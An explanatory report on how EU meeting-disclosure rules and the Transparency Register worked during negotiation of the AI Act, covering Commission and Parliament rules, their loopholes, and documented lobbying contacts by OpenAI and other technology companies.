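# EU meeting-disclosure rules and the record of AI Act lobbying

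## Who makes EU law and what the lobby register records

The European Union requires some of the people who write its laws to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The EU calls lobbyists "interest representatives", a term that covers charities, trade unions and think tanks as well as companies. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has required its top officials to publish these meetings since December 2014. The European Parliament, which amends and votes on the laws, has since 2019 required the same of members who lead work on a law. Both rules were in force between 2021 and 2024, while the EU negotiated its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Watchdog groups have based their counts of AI Act lobbying on these published meetings.

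### How a proposal becomes law

Most EU laws follow the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, the Parliament and the Council of the EU each examine and amend it, and it becomes law once both accept the same wording.

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, a power that the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) calls a "quasi-monopoly of legislative initiative". Twenty-seven Commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission for five-year terms and take decisions jointly. Each has a cabinet, a private office of political advisers under a chief of staff. The permanent civil service works in departments called Directorates-General, each headed by a senior civil servant, the Director-General. The Commissioner gives the Director-General policy direction and receives proposals in return, according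 to *Deep Dive Into the Commission Organisation* (2023), a set of slides from WITA, a Washington trade-policy association. A lobbyist who wants to shape a draft can usefully approach the Commissioner, a cabinet adviser or the department. The best time is early, because the Commission consults interested parties and assesses the likely impact before it publishes a proposal.

The Council represents the national governments. Working parties of national experts go through the technical details, the member states' ambassadors to the EU (a committee known as Coreper) handle the politically sensitive points, and ministers adopt the result. The country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates on behalf of the rest. The Council often agrees on a "general approach", an early indication of its political position, before the Parliament votes on its own position.

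In the Parliament, the committee handling a proposal assigns it to a political group. That group picks a rapporteur, the Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. The other groups can appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal and negotiate for their own groups. The committee chair runs the committee's meetings and chairs the Parliament's team in negotiations with the Council.

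Those negotiations take place in trilogues, closed meetings at which the Parliament and the Council look for a common text and the Commission acts as broker. The Parliament at first sent only the committee chair and the rapporteur, but it soon added the shadow rapporteurs to strengthen its negotiating position (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Although the formal procedure allows up to three readings, in the 2019–2024 term the two institutions agreed every law under it at first reading or early in the second, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. Each institution must still approve a trilogue deal by a formal vote, but by then a small group has settled most of the wording. The 2019 disclosure rule binds the Parliament's members of that group, who are the rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs.

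### The AI Act from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Two parliamentary committees shared the file, one responsible for the internal market and consumer protection and the other for civil liberties and justice, so the Parliament had two co-rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats group, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, took up the role in December 2021. The Council adopted its general approach in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023.

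Trilogues began that month and continued in July, September, October and December, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The Parliament passed the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force twenty days later, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

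The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of what people use them for and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Council added some in 2022, and the Parliament went further in 2023 with layered duties that applied to the underlying models. These duties were the main target of lobbying because they would fall directly on the few large companies that build the models, and because they were not settled until the last trilogue.

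### What "mandatory" means in the Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of interest representatives. The Parliament had opened a register of its own in 1995 and the Commission another in 2008, and the two institutions merged them in June 2011. About 4,000 organisations were in the joint register at its start and over 6,600 three years later, by the count in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EP-Commission Joint Transparency Register* (2014). Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, found 17,269 in April 2026, as Kergueno (2026) reports in *Who really has the EU’s ear?*

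Registration was voluntary at first, and the Parliament had been calling for a mandatory register since 2008. The Commission maintained that Article 352, the treaty article proposed as a legal basis, would not support one, so the institutions instead negotiated an agreement on how each of them would behave. The European Parliament's *Inter-institutional agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register for lobbyists* traces the talks from the Commission's draft in September 2016 to their end on 15 December 2020. The Council, until then only an observer, joined the agreement as a full party. It took effect on 1 July 2021, little more than two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so nearly all of the Act's negotiation took place under the agreement.

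The *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory transparency register* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) binds the three institutions that signed it but, despite its title, places no general legal duty on lobbyists. Under its principle of "conditionality", each institution decides which contacts it will refuse to anyone who is not in the register. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* for applicants still describe registration as voluntary, but add that a lobbyist who wants one of the restricted contacts has to register first. A company can write position papers, draft amendments and run an advertising campaign against a bill without registering, as long as it does not need one of those contacts.

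The institutions have drawn the line in different places.

| Institution | Contacts that require registration | Contacts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets and, since January 2025, with all managers; an organisation's seat in an expert group | Meetings with officials below management level |
| Council | Meetings with the Secretary-General and Directors-General of its secretariat; the secretariat's briefings for lobbyists; speaking at its public events | Meetings with the secretariat's other staff |
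| Parliament | Long-term access passes; speaking at committee hearings; taking part in intergroups (informal cross-party groups of MEPs); since May 2025, meetings with managers in its administration | Meetings with MEPs |

The last cell matters most for the AI Act. The Parliament recommends, but does not require, that MEPs meet only registered lobbyists. Kergueno counts this gap among the register's "severe loopholes". A company with no entry in the register could lawfully meet Benifei or Tudorache to discuss the text, though as rapporteurs they had to publish the meeting.

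The Council's row is sparse for another reason. Its secretariat supports the negotiations, but national ministers and diplomats conduct them, and the agreement lets each member state decide what to ask of lobbyists who approach its diplomats in Brussels. All the member states have, however, signed a political declaration on the subject, and the EU Transparency Register lists it among the measures that require registration.

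According to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows parliamentary files, the Parliament approved the agreement by 645 votes to 5, with 49 abstentions, but in the same decision it called for a register based on binding legislation and regretted that the conditions applied only to the most senior staff.

### Who belongs in the register, and what they declare

Anyone who tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making counts as an interest representative, wherever they are based and whatever channel they use. The agreement covers meetings, responses to consultations, campaigns, open letters, opinion polls and research that a lobbyist commissions. No minimum size applies, so an organisation with one employee who spends a tenth of their time on such work belongs in the register.

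The rules exempt member state governments and, in most cases, the governments of other countries, along with political parties, churches and private individuals who speak only for themselves. Lawyers need not register for representing a client in proceedings or advising one on how to comply with existing law. Two other exemptions are relevant to technology policy. Spontaneous meetings and purely private or social ones do not count as lobbying, and neither do answers to direct and specific requests from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. Companies facing regulation hold much of the technical knowledge in this field, so the second exemption could cover a good deal of influential contact, though only when the institution has asked for it.

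When an organisation registers, it names the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations. It describes its goals, lists the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence, and estimates how many people work on this, in full-time equivalents. It also lists the associations it belongs to, which matters because a large company often lobbies through several at once.

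The financial part depends on whose interests the organisation represents:

- Companies and trade associations declare what they spend on EU lobbying in a year, as a range. The top range is open-ended, at €10 million or more.
- Consultancies and law firms that lobby for others declare what each client pays them, again as a range.
- Organisations that represent no commercial interest declare their whole budget and their main sources of funding, and name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget.

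None of these figures is broken down by individual law. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) cites Meta's declared spending of over €10 million a year. That total covers everything the company lobbies on in Brussels, so nobody can tell from it how much Meta spent lobbying on the AI Act.

Organisations write their own register entries. A joint secretariat of the three institutions screens each application and spot-checks older entries. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials who help to run the register, reports that the secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing registrations in 2024. If a registrant breaks the code of conduct, the secretariat can remove it from the register, bar it from registering again for up to two years and publish the fact, but it cannot impose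 fines. *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of Dataharvest training slides for investigative journalists, describes the sanctions as weak and warns of "unreliable or implausible data". It describes everything in the register as self-declared except the list of people with Parliament access passes and the list of Commission meetings.

### Register entries and meeting entries

That second exemption points to the difference between register entries and meeting entries, which are easy to confuse because both can appear on the same web page. An organisation writes its own register entry to describe itself and must update it every year. A meeting entry records one contact on one day and comes from the Commissioner's office or the MEP who held the meeting.

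The entry for a Commission meeting lists the names of the Commissioner, cabinet members or managers who took part, the organisation they met, and the date, place and subject. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice* on these records, the Commission does not publish the names of the organisation's representatives unless the lobbyist is a self-employed individual registered as such. Meeting entries include nothing about money or staff. A register entry can list the AI Act among an organisation's targets without showing whom the organisation talked to about it.

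A registration number links an organisation's entry in the register to the records of its meetings. Every organisation gets a unique public number when the secretariat accepts its application, and the code of conduct requires lobbyists to give it whenever they deal with an EU institution. When Commission staff log a meeting, their system takes the organisation's name from the register, and the meeting is then also listed in that organisation's entry.

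BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' associations with register number 3978240953-79, is an example of how the link can be used. LobbyFacts, a database that two campaign groups run, has a copy of the federation's register entry from 6 December 2024 on its *BUSINESSEUROPE* page. In that entry, the federation declared lobbying costs of €6 million to €6.5 million for 2023 and the equivalent of 31 full-time lobbyists. The same page gives 451 high-level Commission meetings, counted from entries that Commission offices had logged.

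The Parliament's meeting records are linked to the register less reliably than the Commission's. Kergueno found that only slightly over half of MEPs make a practice of entering an organisation under its registered name. Transparency International's Brussels office, for example, appears as "TI Europe" and "Transparency EU" as well as under its official name. Integrity Watch EU, the group's data platform, therefore merges Commission meetings with register data but keeps MEP meetings separate. Navarro and colleagues describe the Parliament's meeting records as now connected to the register, and some do appear in organisations' entries. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the connection works only when an MEP selects the registered organisation instead of typing another name. Anyone counting a company's meetings with MEPs has to search for every version of its name.

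Several hundred organisations have re-registered under a different number, according to LobbyFacts, so a search on the current number can miss older meetings. The register's country field is also unreliable, because an organisation may give the address of a subsidiary instead of its headquarters. Google's entry lists it in Ireland, so a count of American companies based on that field would leave it out.

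## How the Commission publishes its meetings and turns away unregistered lobbyists

The Commission's meeting entries go back to a promise Jean-Claude Juncker made to the Parliament in July 2014, before he took office as Commission President that November. He said he wanted ordinary people "to know who has been to see who", as EUbusiness' *Commission commits to enhanced transparency* (2014) records. Within weeks of taking office, his Commission required its top officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists and told them to refuse meetings with anyone not on the register. Two formal decisions established the duty to publish, but the duty to turn away unregistered lobbyists began as an internal instruction, and for Directors-General it had a weaker basis until the end of 2024.

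### What the 2014 decisions required

The *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014/839) made each Commissioner responsible for publishing their own meetings and those of their cabinet. A companion decision (2014/838) put the same duty on Directors-General and heads of service. Both applied from 1 December 2014, and the two texts are almost identical apart from whom they cover.

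The Commission had to publish an entry online within two weeks of the meeting, listing the date, place, official, organisation and subject. None of these fields covered what anyone argued for, so an entry with the subject "AI Act" could refer to a courtesy call or an hour spent on draft amendments.

The decisions defined a meeting as a "bilateral encounter", organised on the initiative of either side, to discuss EU policy-making or its implementation. This excluded spontaneous, private and social encounters, as well as those that formed part of an administrative procedure under EU law. Public events were also excluded because information about them was already public. A round table with several companies was arguably not bilateral, and a letter or position paper was not an encounter.

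Officials also did not have to publish meetings with political parties, with churches and philosophical organisations in their formal dialogue with the EU, or with the "social partners" (employers' federations and trade unions) in the formal social dialogue. They would still have to publish a meeting with an employers' federation about the AI Act, because that was ordinary lobbying.

The exemption for public authorities had more effect on the AI Act. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the anti-corporate-lobbying group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that the US government sent European policymakers suggested edits in August 2023 and that the French government opposed the planned duties on large AI models as too stringent. A Commissioner could have met either government about this without publishing anything. Meetings with other EU bodies were exempt as well. In December 2021, the Commission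 answered criticism of gaps in its meeting records by saying it did not have to list meetings with members of the EU Court of Auditors, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service.

An office could also withhold an entry if publication "could undermine" certain interests, including a person's safety or privacy, the EU's economic policy, market stability, sensitive commercial information, and court cases or investigations. The list also covered any other important public interest that the EU recognises, which gave offices considerable discretion. The decisions did not require an office to disclose that it had withheld an entry, so an outsider could not tell a withheld meeting from one that never took place.

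The decisions also did not provide for checks or penalties. Agence Europe's *Decisions on increasing meetings transparency* (2014) called publication a "moral obligation" for this reason. In July 2016, Frans Timmermans, the Commission's First Vice-President, confirmed in answer to a written question from the MEP Matt Carthy that the Commission had no monitoring system. E-contrast's blog post *European Parliament* (2016) reproduces the full exchange. Timmermans argued that stakeholders, journalists and citizens could check the published information themselves. This works for late or vague entries, which anyone can see, but works poorly for missing ones, because often only the people in the room know that a meeting took place.

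### Where "no registration, no meeting" came from

Juncker made registration a condition for meetings in the Commission's Working Methods for 2014–2019, a communication to its staff dated 11 November 2014, rather than in either of the 2014 decisions. The wording, as quoted by EUbusiness, is that "Commissioners, as a rule, must not meet" organisations or self-employed individuals who are not on the register. Carthy asked why the Commission had not put the rule in one of its decisions, which would have given it much greater legal significance. Timmermans replied that the Working Methods, which the President lays down, were an appropriate place for internal instructions.

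The quoted sentence mentions only Commissioners, but Timmermans wrote that the rule also covered cabinet members and Directors-General. The Commission described the rule more strictly in some documents than in others. In its 2016 questions and answers on the *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register*, it wrote that Directors-General "will not meet" anybody outside the register. In a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, it wrote that "as a rule" they "should only meet" registered lobbyists.

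The rule for Commissioners and their cabinets became firmer in 2018. Article 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 31 January 2018 on a Code of Conduct* (2018) drops the earlier qualifier "as a rule" and provides that they "shall meet only" registered organisations and self-employed individuals, as far as these fall within the register's scope. The article does not mention Directors-General, because the code applies only to members of the Commission. In December 2024, the Commission wrote the condition into a decision for its managers, who include Directors-General. It stated in the preamble that Commissioners and cabinets already observed the condition and that it should now apply to managers too.

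Throughout the AI Act negotiations, a formal code barred Commissioners and their cabinets from meeting unregistered lobbyists, while the bar on Directors-General seems to have rested on internal instructions. Departments may not have noticed the difference. In AsktheEU's *Meetings of members of the General Department FISMA*, the financial services department told an applicant that its Director-General "may only meet" registered lobbyists, as if the same rule applied to everyone.

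The applicant in that case, who was using a public website for access-to-documents requests, also said they understood that officials could not add a meeting with an unregistered lobbyist to the published list. This is consistent with the Commission's system, which takes organisations' names from the register. If the applicant was right, a Director-General who met an unregistered company could not have published the meeting, and there would have been no public record of the breach.

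The rule pushed lobbyists to register. In a 2016 speech on the European Commission's plans to extend the rule to the other institutions, Timmermans counted about 4,000 new entries in the register since the rule was introduced, more than half the register's 2014 total.

### The officials below Director-General

Before 2025, the duty to publish covered about 400 people, according to Agence Europe's *'von der Leyen II' Commission adopts its internal working rules*. Deputy Directors-General, directors, heads of unit and their policy officers did not have to publish meetings or refuse unregistered lobbyists. Timmermans had defended this limit in his answer to Carthy, writing that the rules applied to those with special responsibilities and that extending them to all staff would create paperwork without proportionate benefit. The Commission only advised other staff to check whether lobbyists were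 registered and to encourage unregistered ones to join the register.

That left out most of the people who handled the detail of the AI Act. The department responsible was DG CONNECT, which deals with digital policy, and its units did the drafting and technical work. Anyone who wanted to know which companies those units had met had to file an access-to-documents request. Bram Vranken did so in *Meetings on the AI Act*, asking for the records of stakeholder meetings with units A.1 and A.2. Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 97 meetings on AI in 2023 also covers only senior Commission officials.

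### OpenAI's contacts with the Commission in 2022 and 2023

Lobbying by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how much could happen below that level. Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained Commission documents about it through access-to-documents requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes meetings in June 2022 and March 2023 and a paper that the company sent in between. Margarida da Silva asked DG CONNECT for its minutes and correspondence with OpenAI, and the file names in the reply, shown in *Exchanges with OpenAI*, refer to two more meetings. Henning (2023), in *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, obtained the records of another meeting, with the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commissioner in charge of competition.

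| Date | Contact | Officials involved | Did the 2014 rules require an entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2022 | Meeting | Probably unit A.2 of DG CONNECT | No, unless a more senior official joined |
| 16 June 2022 | Meeting in Brussels with three OpenAI staff | Commission officials of unknown rank | Only if a Director-General, cabinet member or Commissioner took part |
| September 2022 | Seven-page White Paper | Commission and Council officials | No, because it was a document |
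| Date unclear | Meeting in San Francisco | Unclear | Depends on who took part |
| 31 March 2023 | Meeting with a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features | Roberto Viola, Director-General of DG CONNECT | Yes, by 14 April 2023 |
| 31 May 2023 | Meeting | Members of Vestager's cabinet | Yes, by 14 June 2023 |

According to the Commission's record of the June 2022 meeting, OpenAI worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, a category with strict legal duties. One official told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI did so three months later in the White Paper, which argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The paper opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that could pass for human work. It also sought room to update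 systems quickly for safety reasons, and exceptions for some uses in education and employment.

The version the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, so the match between OpenAI's requests and the text cannot show how much its own contacts contributed. A reader who relied on published entries could have missed this stage of OpenAI's lobbying.

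The evidence is incomplete on whether entries were published for the two 2023 meetings that required them. Henning filed his request on 9 June, nine days after the meeting with Vestager's cabinet, and already knew the date and who had taken part. The cabinet had most likely published the meeting, although he may have heard of it some other way. Neither TIME's article nor da Silva's correspondence establishes whether Viola published his meeting or gives the date OpenAI joined the register. OpenAI did not need to register to meet unit-level staff in 2022, but Vestager's cabinet should not have met it in May 2023 unless it had registered by then.

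Access-to-documents requests were a slow substitute for published entries. Da Silva filed hers on 4 May 2023, and the Commission had 15 working days to answer. DG CONNECT extended the deadline once, missed it, and then sent a long series of almost identical apologies. In September she appealed to the Commission's Secretariat-General, quoting the Ombudsman's statement that "access delayed is access denied". The Secretariat-General extended its own deadline to 10 November and released the files only after that date had passed. By then the Parliament had long since voted on its position, and the trilogues were nearly or completely over.

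### What the December 2024 decisions changed

On 4 December 2024, at the first meeting of Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission, the Commissioners replaced both 2014 decisions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and their cabinets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers everyone in a management post, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit. These managers must publish their meetings and may meet only registered lobbyists. For Directors-General, the registration requirement is now set by a formal decision. According to the MEP Daniel Freund, the change added 1,100 people, so the rules now bind around 1,500.

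The other major change is that officials must publish minutes as well as the five fields. The minutes must give the main points and positions from the meeting, along with any conclusions, and are due within the same two weeks. Before this change, an outsider who wanted to know what a lobbyist had told the Commission usually had to do what da Silva did.

The current rules also drop the word "bilateral" from the definition of a meeting, so a round table with several companies now counts. They remove the clause that let offices withhold entries on grounds such as commercial sensitivity. Churches and political parties remain exempt, but party-affiliated organisations and the offices that churches set up to deal with the EU no longer are. The 2014 rules allowed the Commission to publish the names of attending lobbyists with their consent, but the published record now always omits them.

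The new texts also adopt the register's exemption for answers to "direct and specific" requests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had provided its White Paper "at the request of policymakers", although the paper argued for changes to the law. A company that presented such a paper at a meeting today could try to claim the exemption, though proposals for amendments go well beyond factual information. A paper sent by email would need no entry under either set of rules. Meetings with policy officers also remain exempt if no manager takes part.

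The EU Transparency Register's notice, *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024), appeared on its website on 12 December, less than three weeks before the new rules began to apply on 1 January 2025. The old decisions had lapsed when the new ones entered into force on 6 December, so on a literal reading no decision required anyone to publish a meeting for the rest of that month.

### How the rules have worked since January 2025

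The number of entries rose at once. In *New data, more corporate access?*, Kergueno (2025) counted 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous Commission. A year later, Kergueno found that the total had reached 27,523 by late April 2026, more than in the whole of von der Leyen's first term. These figures overstate the number of separate meetings, because Integrity Watch EU counts a meeting once for each organisation that attended. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that much of the Commission's contact with lobbyists had been taking place below Director-General level.

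The register also grew, from nearly 13,000 organisations in April 2025 to over 17,000 a year later. Kergueno attributes the increase largely to the new conditions at the Commission and the Parliament. If that is right, thousands of organisations had not needed to register under the old conditions.

Officials' compliance is harder to check, because nobody outside the Commission has a list of the meetings they should have published. Von der Leyen herself had published only three by April 2025, and outsiders cannot tell from the entries whether she met few lobbyists or left some meetings out.

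The data also became harder to search in 2024, when the Commission stopped assigning each meeting to a topic category. Anyone looking for meetings on the AI Act now has to search for keywords in the subject lines, which officials write themselves. Kergueno found 492 meetings on digital policy this way in the first four months, including some on the AI Act. A search for AI would miss a conversation about the Act listed under a heading such as "competitiveness" or "simplification".

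Detailed minutes can fill that gap, as a later OpenAI meeting shows. On 24 September 2025 the company met the office of Teresa Ribera, the Commissioner responsible for competition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* quotes the subject line from the minutes, "Competition policy and Digital Markets Act", which does not show what OpenAI wanted. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025), the meeting notes recorded that OpenAI had described its difficulties in competing with entrenched giants and had urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking in users. Bloomberg reported this on 9 October, 15 days after the meeting, whereas da Silva had waited more than six months for comparable records.

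One set of minutes is informative, but the rest may not be as good. The decisions set no minimum level of detail, so two lines on "the main points" might comply. Kergueno's totals count meetings but don't show how many have minutes attached.

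## How the Parliament's 2019 rule applied to the AI Act's negotiators

The Parliament adopted its own publication rule on 31 January 2019, four years after the Commission's took effect. It required only MEPs with a leading role on a law to publish their meetings, and it gave them far longer to do so than the two weeks the Commission allowed. For the AI Act, the rule clearly applied to 16 people. Some negotiators published their meetings only when researchers asked them to, and two had published none by early 2023. The negotiators' assistants never had to publish theirs.

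### The vote of 31 January 2019

The rule was part of a larger revision of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure that also covered harassment, parliamentary questions and intergroups. Richard Corbett, a British MEP from the Socialists and Democrats, drafted the revision for the constitutional affairs committee, which tabled it in December 2018. According to the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2018), a summary of the committee's text, the committee had already required some MEPs to publish their meetings and only recommended it for others. The full Parliament kept that distinction.

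The European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, pushed through a secret ballot on the lobbying provisions. The rival Greens/EFA group called this "extremely unusual" in a press release, *MEPs vote for new rules on lobbying in major victory for transparency* (2019), and accused the EPP of hiding its votes from the public.

MEPs voted on the lobbying rules by secret ballot, so nobody can look up how any one of them voted. The European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2019) records the official result for the whole package as 496 votes to 114, with 33 abstentions. MEPs cast that final vote by name, and Parltrack lists Benifei among those in favour. The result is a poor measure of support for the lobbying rule, since an MEP could have voted against the rule in the secret ballot and still backed the package. The changes took effect on 11 February, the first day of the next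 plenary session.

### "Shall" and "should"

The 2019 rule was still in force as the committees finished their work on the AI Act, according to the May 2023 edition of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure*. Under Rule 11, rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs "shall" publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists online "for each report". Other MEPs "should" publish theirs, and all MEPs, including the negotiators, "should" meet only registered lobbyists.

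"Shall" creates a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. The Parliament blurred the two in its own summary of the 2019 vote, writing that members in general "will have to publish" their planned meetings, which the rule did not require. The rulebook also guarantees MEPs an independent mandate, and Rule 11 adds that its provisions must not otherwise restrict them in their office. These protections may be why the Parliament stopped at a recommendation where the Commission imposed a ban.

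The words "for each report" tied the duty to publish meetings to a particular law. A rapporteur on the AI Act had to publish a meeting with Google about the Act, but publishing one about online advertising was voluntary unless the MEP also had a leading role in legislation on that subject.

Negotiators had generous deadlines for publishing their meetings. Transparency International EU's *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer* quotes the Parliament's guidance to its members, which told negotiators to publish meetings before the committee vote, or before the plenary vote if they were held after the committee stage. If a meeting was too close to a vote for that, they had until the end of the following week.

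The lead committees did not vote on the AI Act until May 2023, so Benifei or Tudorache could have met a company in December 2021, when they took up the role, and lawfully waited 17 months to publish the meeting. By then the company's competitors and critics would have missed the chance to respond during most of the committee stage. The guidance does not mention trilogues. Read literally, it would have let a negotiator who met a company in July 2023 wait until the next vote on the Act, in early 2024, when the text was no longer open to negotiation.

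Rule 11 set no penalty for a missing entry. The rulebook has a chapter on penalties, but the chapter's title refers to the "standards of conduct", the subject of Rule 10. An MEP who ignored the publication duty seems to have risked little beyond bad publicity.

### The MEPs bound by the rule

Two committees led the work on the Act, so most political groups appointed two shadow rapporteurs. Renew and the Socialists and Democrats each had one shadow rapporteur and one co-rapporteur. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Parliament briefing, lists all twelve shadow rapporteurs.

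| Role on the AI Act | People | Did they have to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-rapporteurs | Brando Benifei (Socialists and Democrats), Dragoș Tudorache (Renew) | Yes |
| Shadow rapporteurs | Deirdre Clune, Axel Voss (EPP); Petar Vitanov (Socialists and Democrats); Svenja Hahn (Renew); Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak (Greens/EFA); Rob Rooken, Kosma Złotowski (European Conservatives and Reformists); Jean-Lin Lacapelle, Jaak Madison (Identity and Democracy); Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná (The Left) | Yes |
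| Chairs of the lead committees | Anna Cavazzini (internal market), Juan Fernando López Aguilar (civil liberties) | Yes |
| Rapporteurs for other committees' opinions | Eva Maydell (industry) and others | Unclear |
| Other MEPs | Everyone else in the Parliament | No, only recommended |
| Staff | MEPs' assistants and political groups' advisers | No |

It is unclear whether the rule covered opinion rapporteurs. Committees that do not lead on a law can send the lead committees an opinion with suggested amendments, and each opinion has its own rapporteur. The European Parliament (2023), in the committees' report on the Act, lists these MEPs separately from Benifei and Tudorache. Rule 11 refers to "rapporteurs" without qualification, which could include them, but it attaches the duty to "each report", and the rulebook distinguishes reports from opinions. Transparency International EU also describes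 publication as voluntary for MEPs "not in charge of legislative files". The rule therefore probably did not cover opinion rapporteurs, which would have left Maydell free not to publish her meetings on the Act.

### Late and missing entries

Compliance was patchy from the start. In 2020 Transparency International found that six of the Parliament's 22 committee chairs had published no meetings since July 2019. A reporter asked all six why, and EUobserver published their answers in *EU parliament chairs explain missing lobbyist meetings*. Cristian Bușoi, who chaired the industry committee, seemed partly unaware of the rule and promised to publish everything. Maria Arena, of the human rights subcommittee, blamed changes in her office.

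López Aguilar was also among the six. His office said he "very seldom meets" people or organisations that fall under the register, and promised to improve its transparency. His civil liberties committee later became one of the two committees in charge of the AI Act.

Another chair, Lucia Ďuriš Nicholsonová, said she had held one relevant meeting and noted that the file had not yet been voted on, which was a fair defence under the Parliament's guidance. An outsider who found no entry could not tell whether an MEP had met nobody, broken the rule or still had time to publish.

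The best-known findings about the AI Act have the same problem. Schyns used meeting data that Parltrack had collected on 16 January 2023 for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory. Some MEPs who were required to publish their meetings did so only after she contacted them. Lacapelle and Madison, the shadow rapporteurs for the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, still published nothing. No MEP in their group had declared any meeting on AI, which Schyns found "highly doubtful".

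Her suspicion is reasonable, because MEPs from other groups had by then declared about a thousand such meetings. But lobbyists may have thought Lacapelle and Madison had too little influence on the text to be worth meeting. EUmatrix's *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index*, which covers the Parliament elected in 2024, finds few declared meetings among the far-right groups and suggests that outside organisations hesitate to approach them.

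Schyns also published her report in February 2023, three months before the committee vote, so under the guidance neither man had yet missed the deadline for declaring meetings on the Act. She found that they had declared nothing by then and had not responded to a prompt, but her report could not cover what they did between its publication and the vote in May.

### The co-rapporteurs' entries during the negotiations

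The available counts do not show how many AI Act meetings Benifei and Tudorache each declared, with whom, or how they described them. Schyns and Corporate Europe Observatory's later report sort the data by lobbyist, type of organisation or political group, not by negotiator. A group's total is not a usable estimate for its negotiator. Renew's figure, for example, combines Tudorache's entries with Hahn's and those of any Renew member who published voluntarily.

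The Parliament's website publishes MEPs' meeting entries for the period on their individual pages, and Transparency International EU's *Parliament meetings*, part of Integrity Watch EU, collects them from July 2019 onwards. It lists each meeting's date, subject and lobbyist, along with the MEP's name, group, country, committee and role. The role column should help separate meetings that MEPs held as rapporteurs from the rest. The dataset has no column for the law's procedure number, so anyone looking for meetings on the AI Act has to rely on the subject the MEP wrote. A count can also change later, because MEPs can add old meetings at any time.

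Missing details are harder to get from the Parliament than from the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that freedom of information requests cannot force MEPs to disclose information about their meetings. Da Silva eventually got DG CONNECT's records of its contacts with OpenAI, but she could not have got Tudorache's notes of a similar meeting that way.

Published entries had no field for what was said in a meeting, so what lobbyists told the negotiators is known mainly where an MEP chose to talk about it. Van Sparrentak told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had shown her what ChatGPT could do, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". She also said that members of Microsoft's ethics team, whom she met in March 2023, had argued for voluntary commitments instead of binding ones.

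### Contacts that needed no entry

The rule's largest gap was that it did not cover meetings with assistants, who do much of the work on a text. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting. This is one person's account, and assistants may overrate their own importance, but the gap left an easy way around the rule. A company could discuss the wording of an amendment with Benifei's or Tudorache's staff, and no one had to disclose the meeting if the MEP was absent.

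The same assistant said that companies build relationships long before a bill arrives. According to the assistant, Microsoft has a team and an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and regularly meets MEPs and their staff, so it already has a connection when a law like the AI Act comes along. The 2019 rule would usually not have covered those earlier meetings, because they did not concern a report.

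Unscheduled contacts were exempt too, and public events offered many opportunities for them. In April 2022, Google sponsored a session at Politico's AI and technology summit, where Marian Croak, a Google vice president, argued against applying the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose models. Benifei and Voss took part in the same session, according to Schyns. Neither had to publish an entry for hearing Google's case there, or for any unplanned conversation afterwards. Schyns does not say whether such a conversation took place.

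Intermediaries can obscure a contact even when an MEP publishes it. Schyns asked Voss about SME Connect, a network for small and medium-sized businesses that also counts large technology companies among its "Friends of SMEs". Voss replied that the network brings companies together to discuss legislation and takes no position of its own. If an MEP met several companies through such a network and listed only the network's name, a search for Google or Microsoft would not find the meeting.

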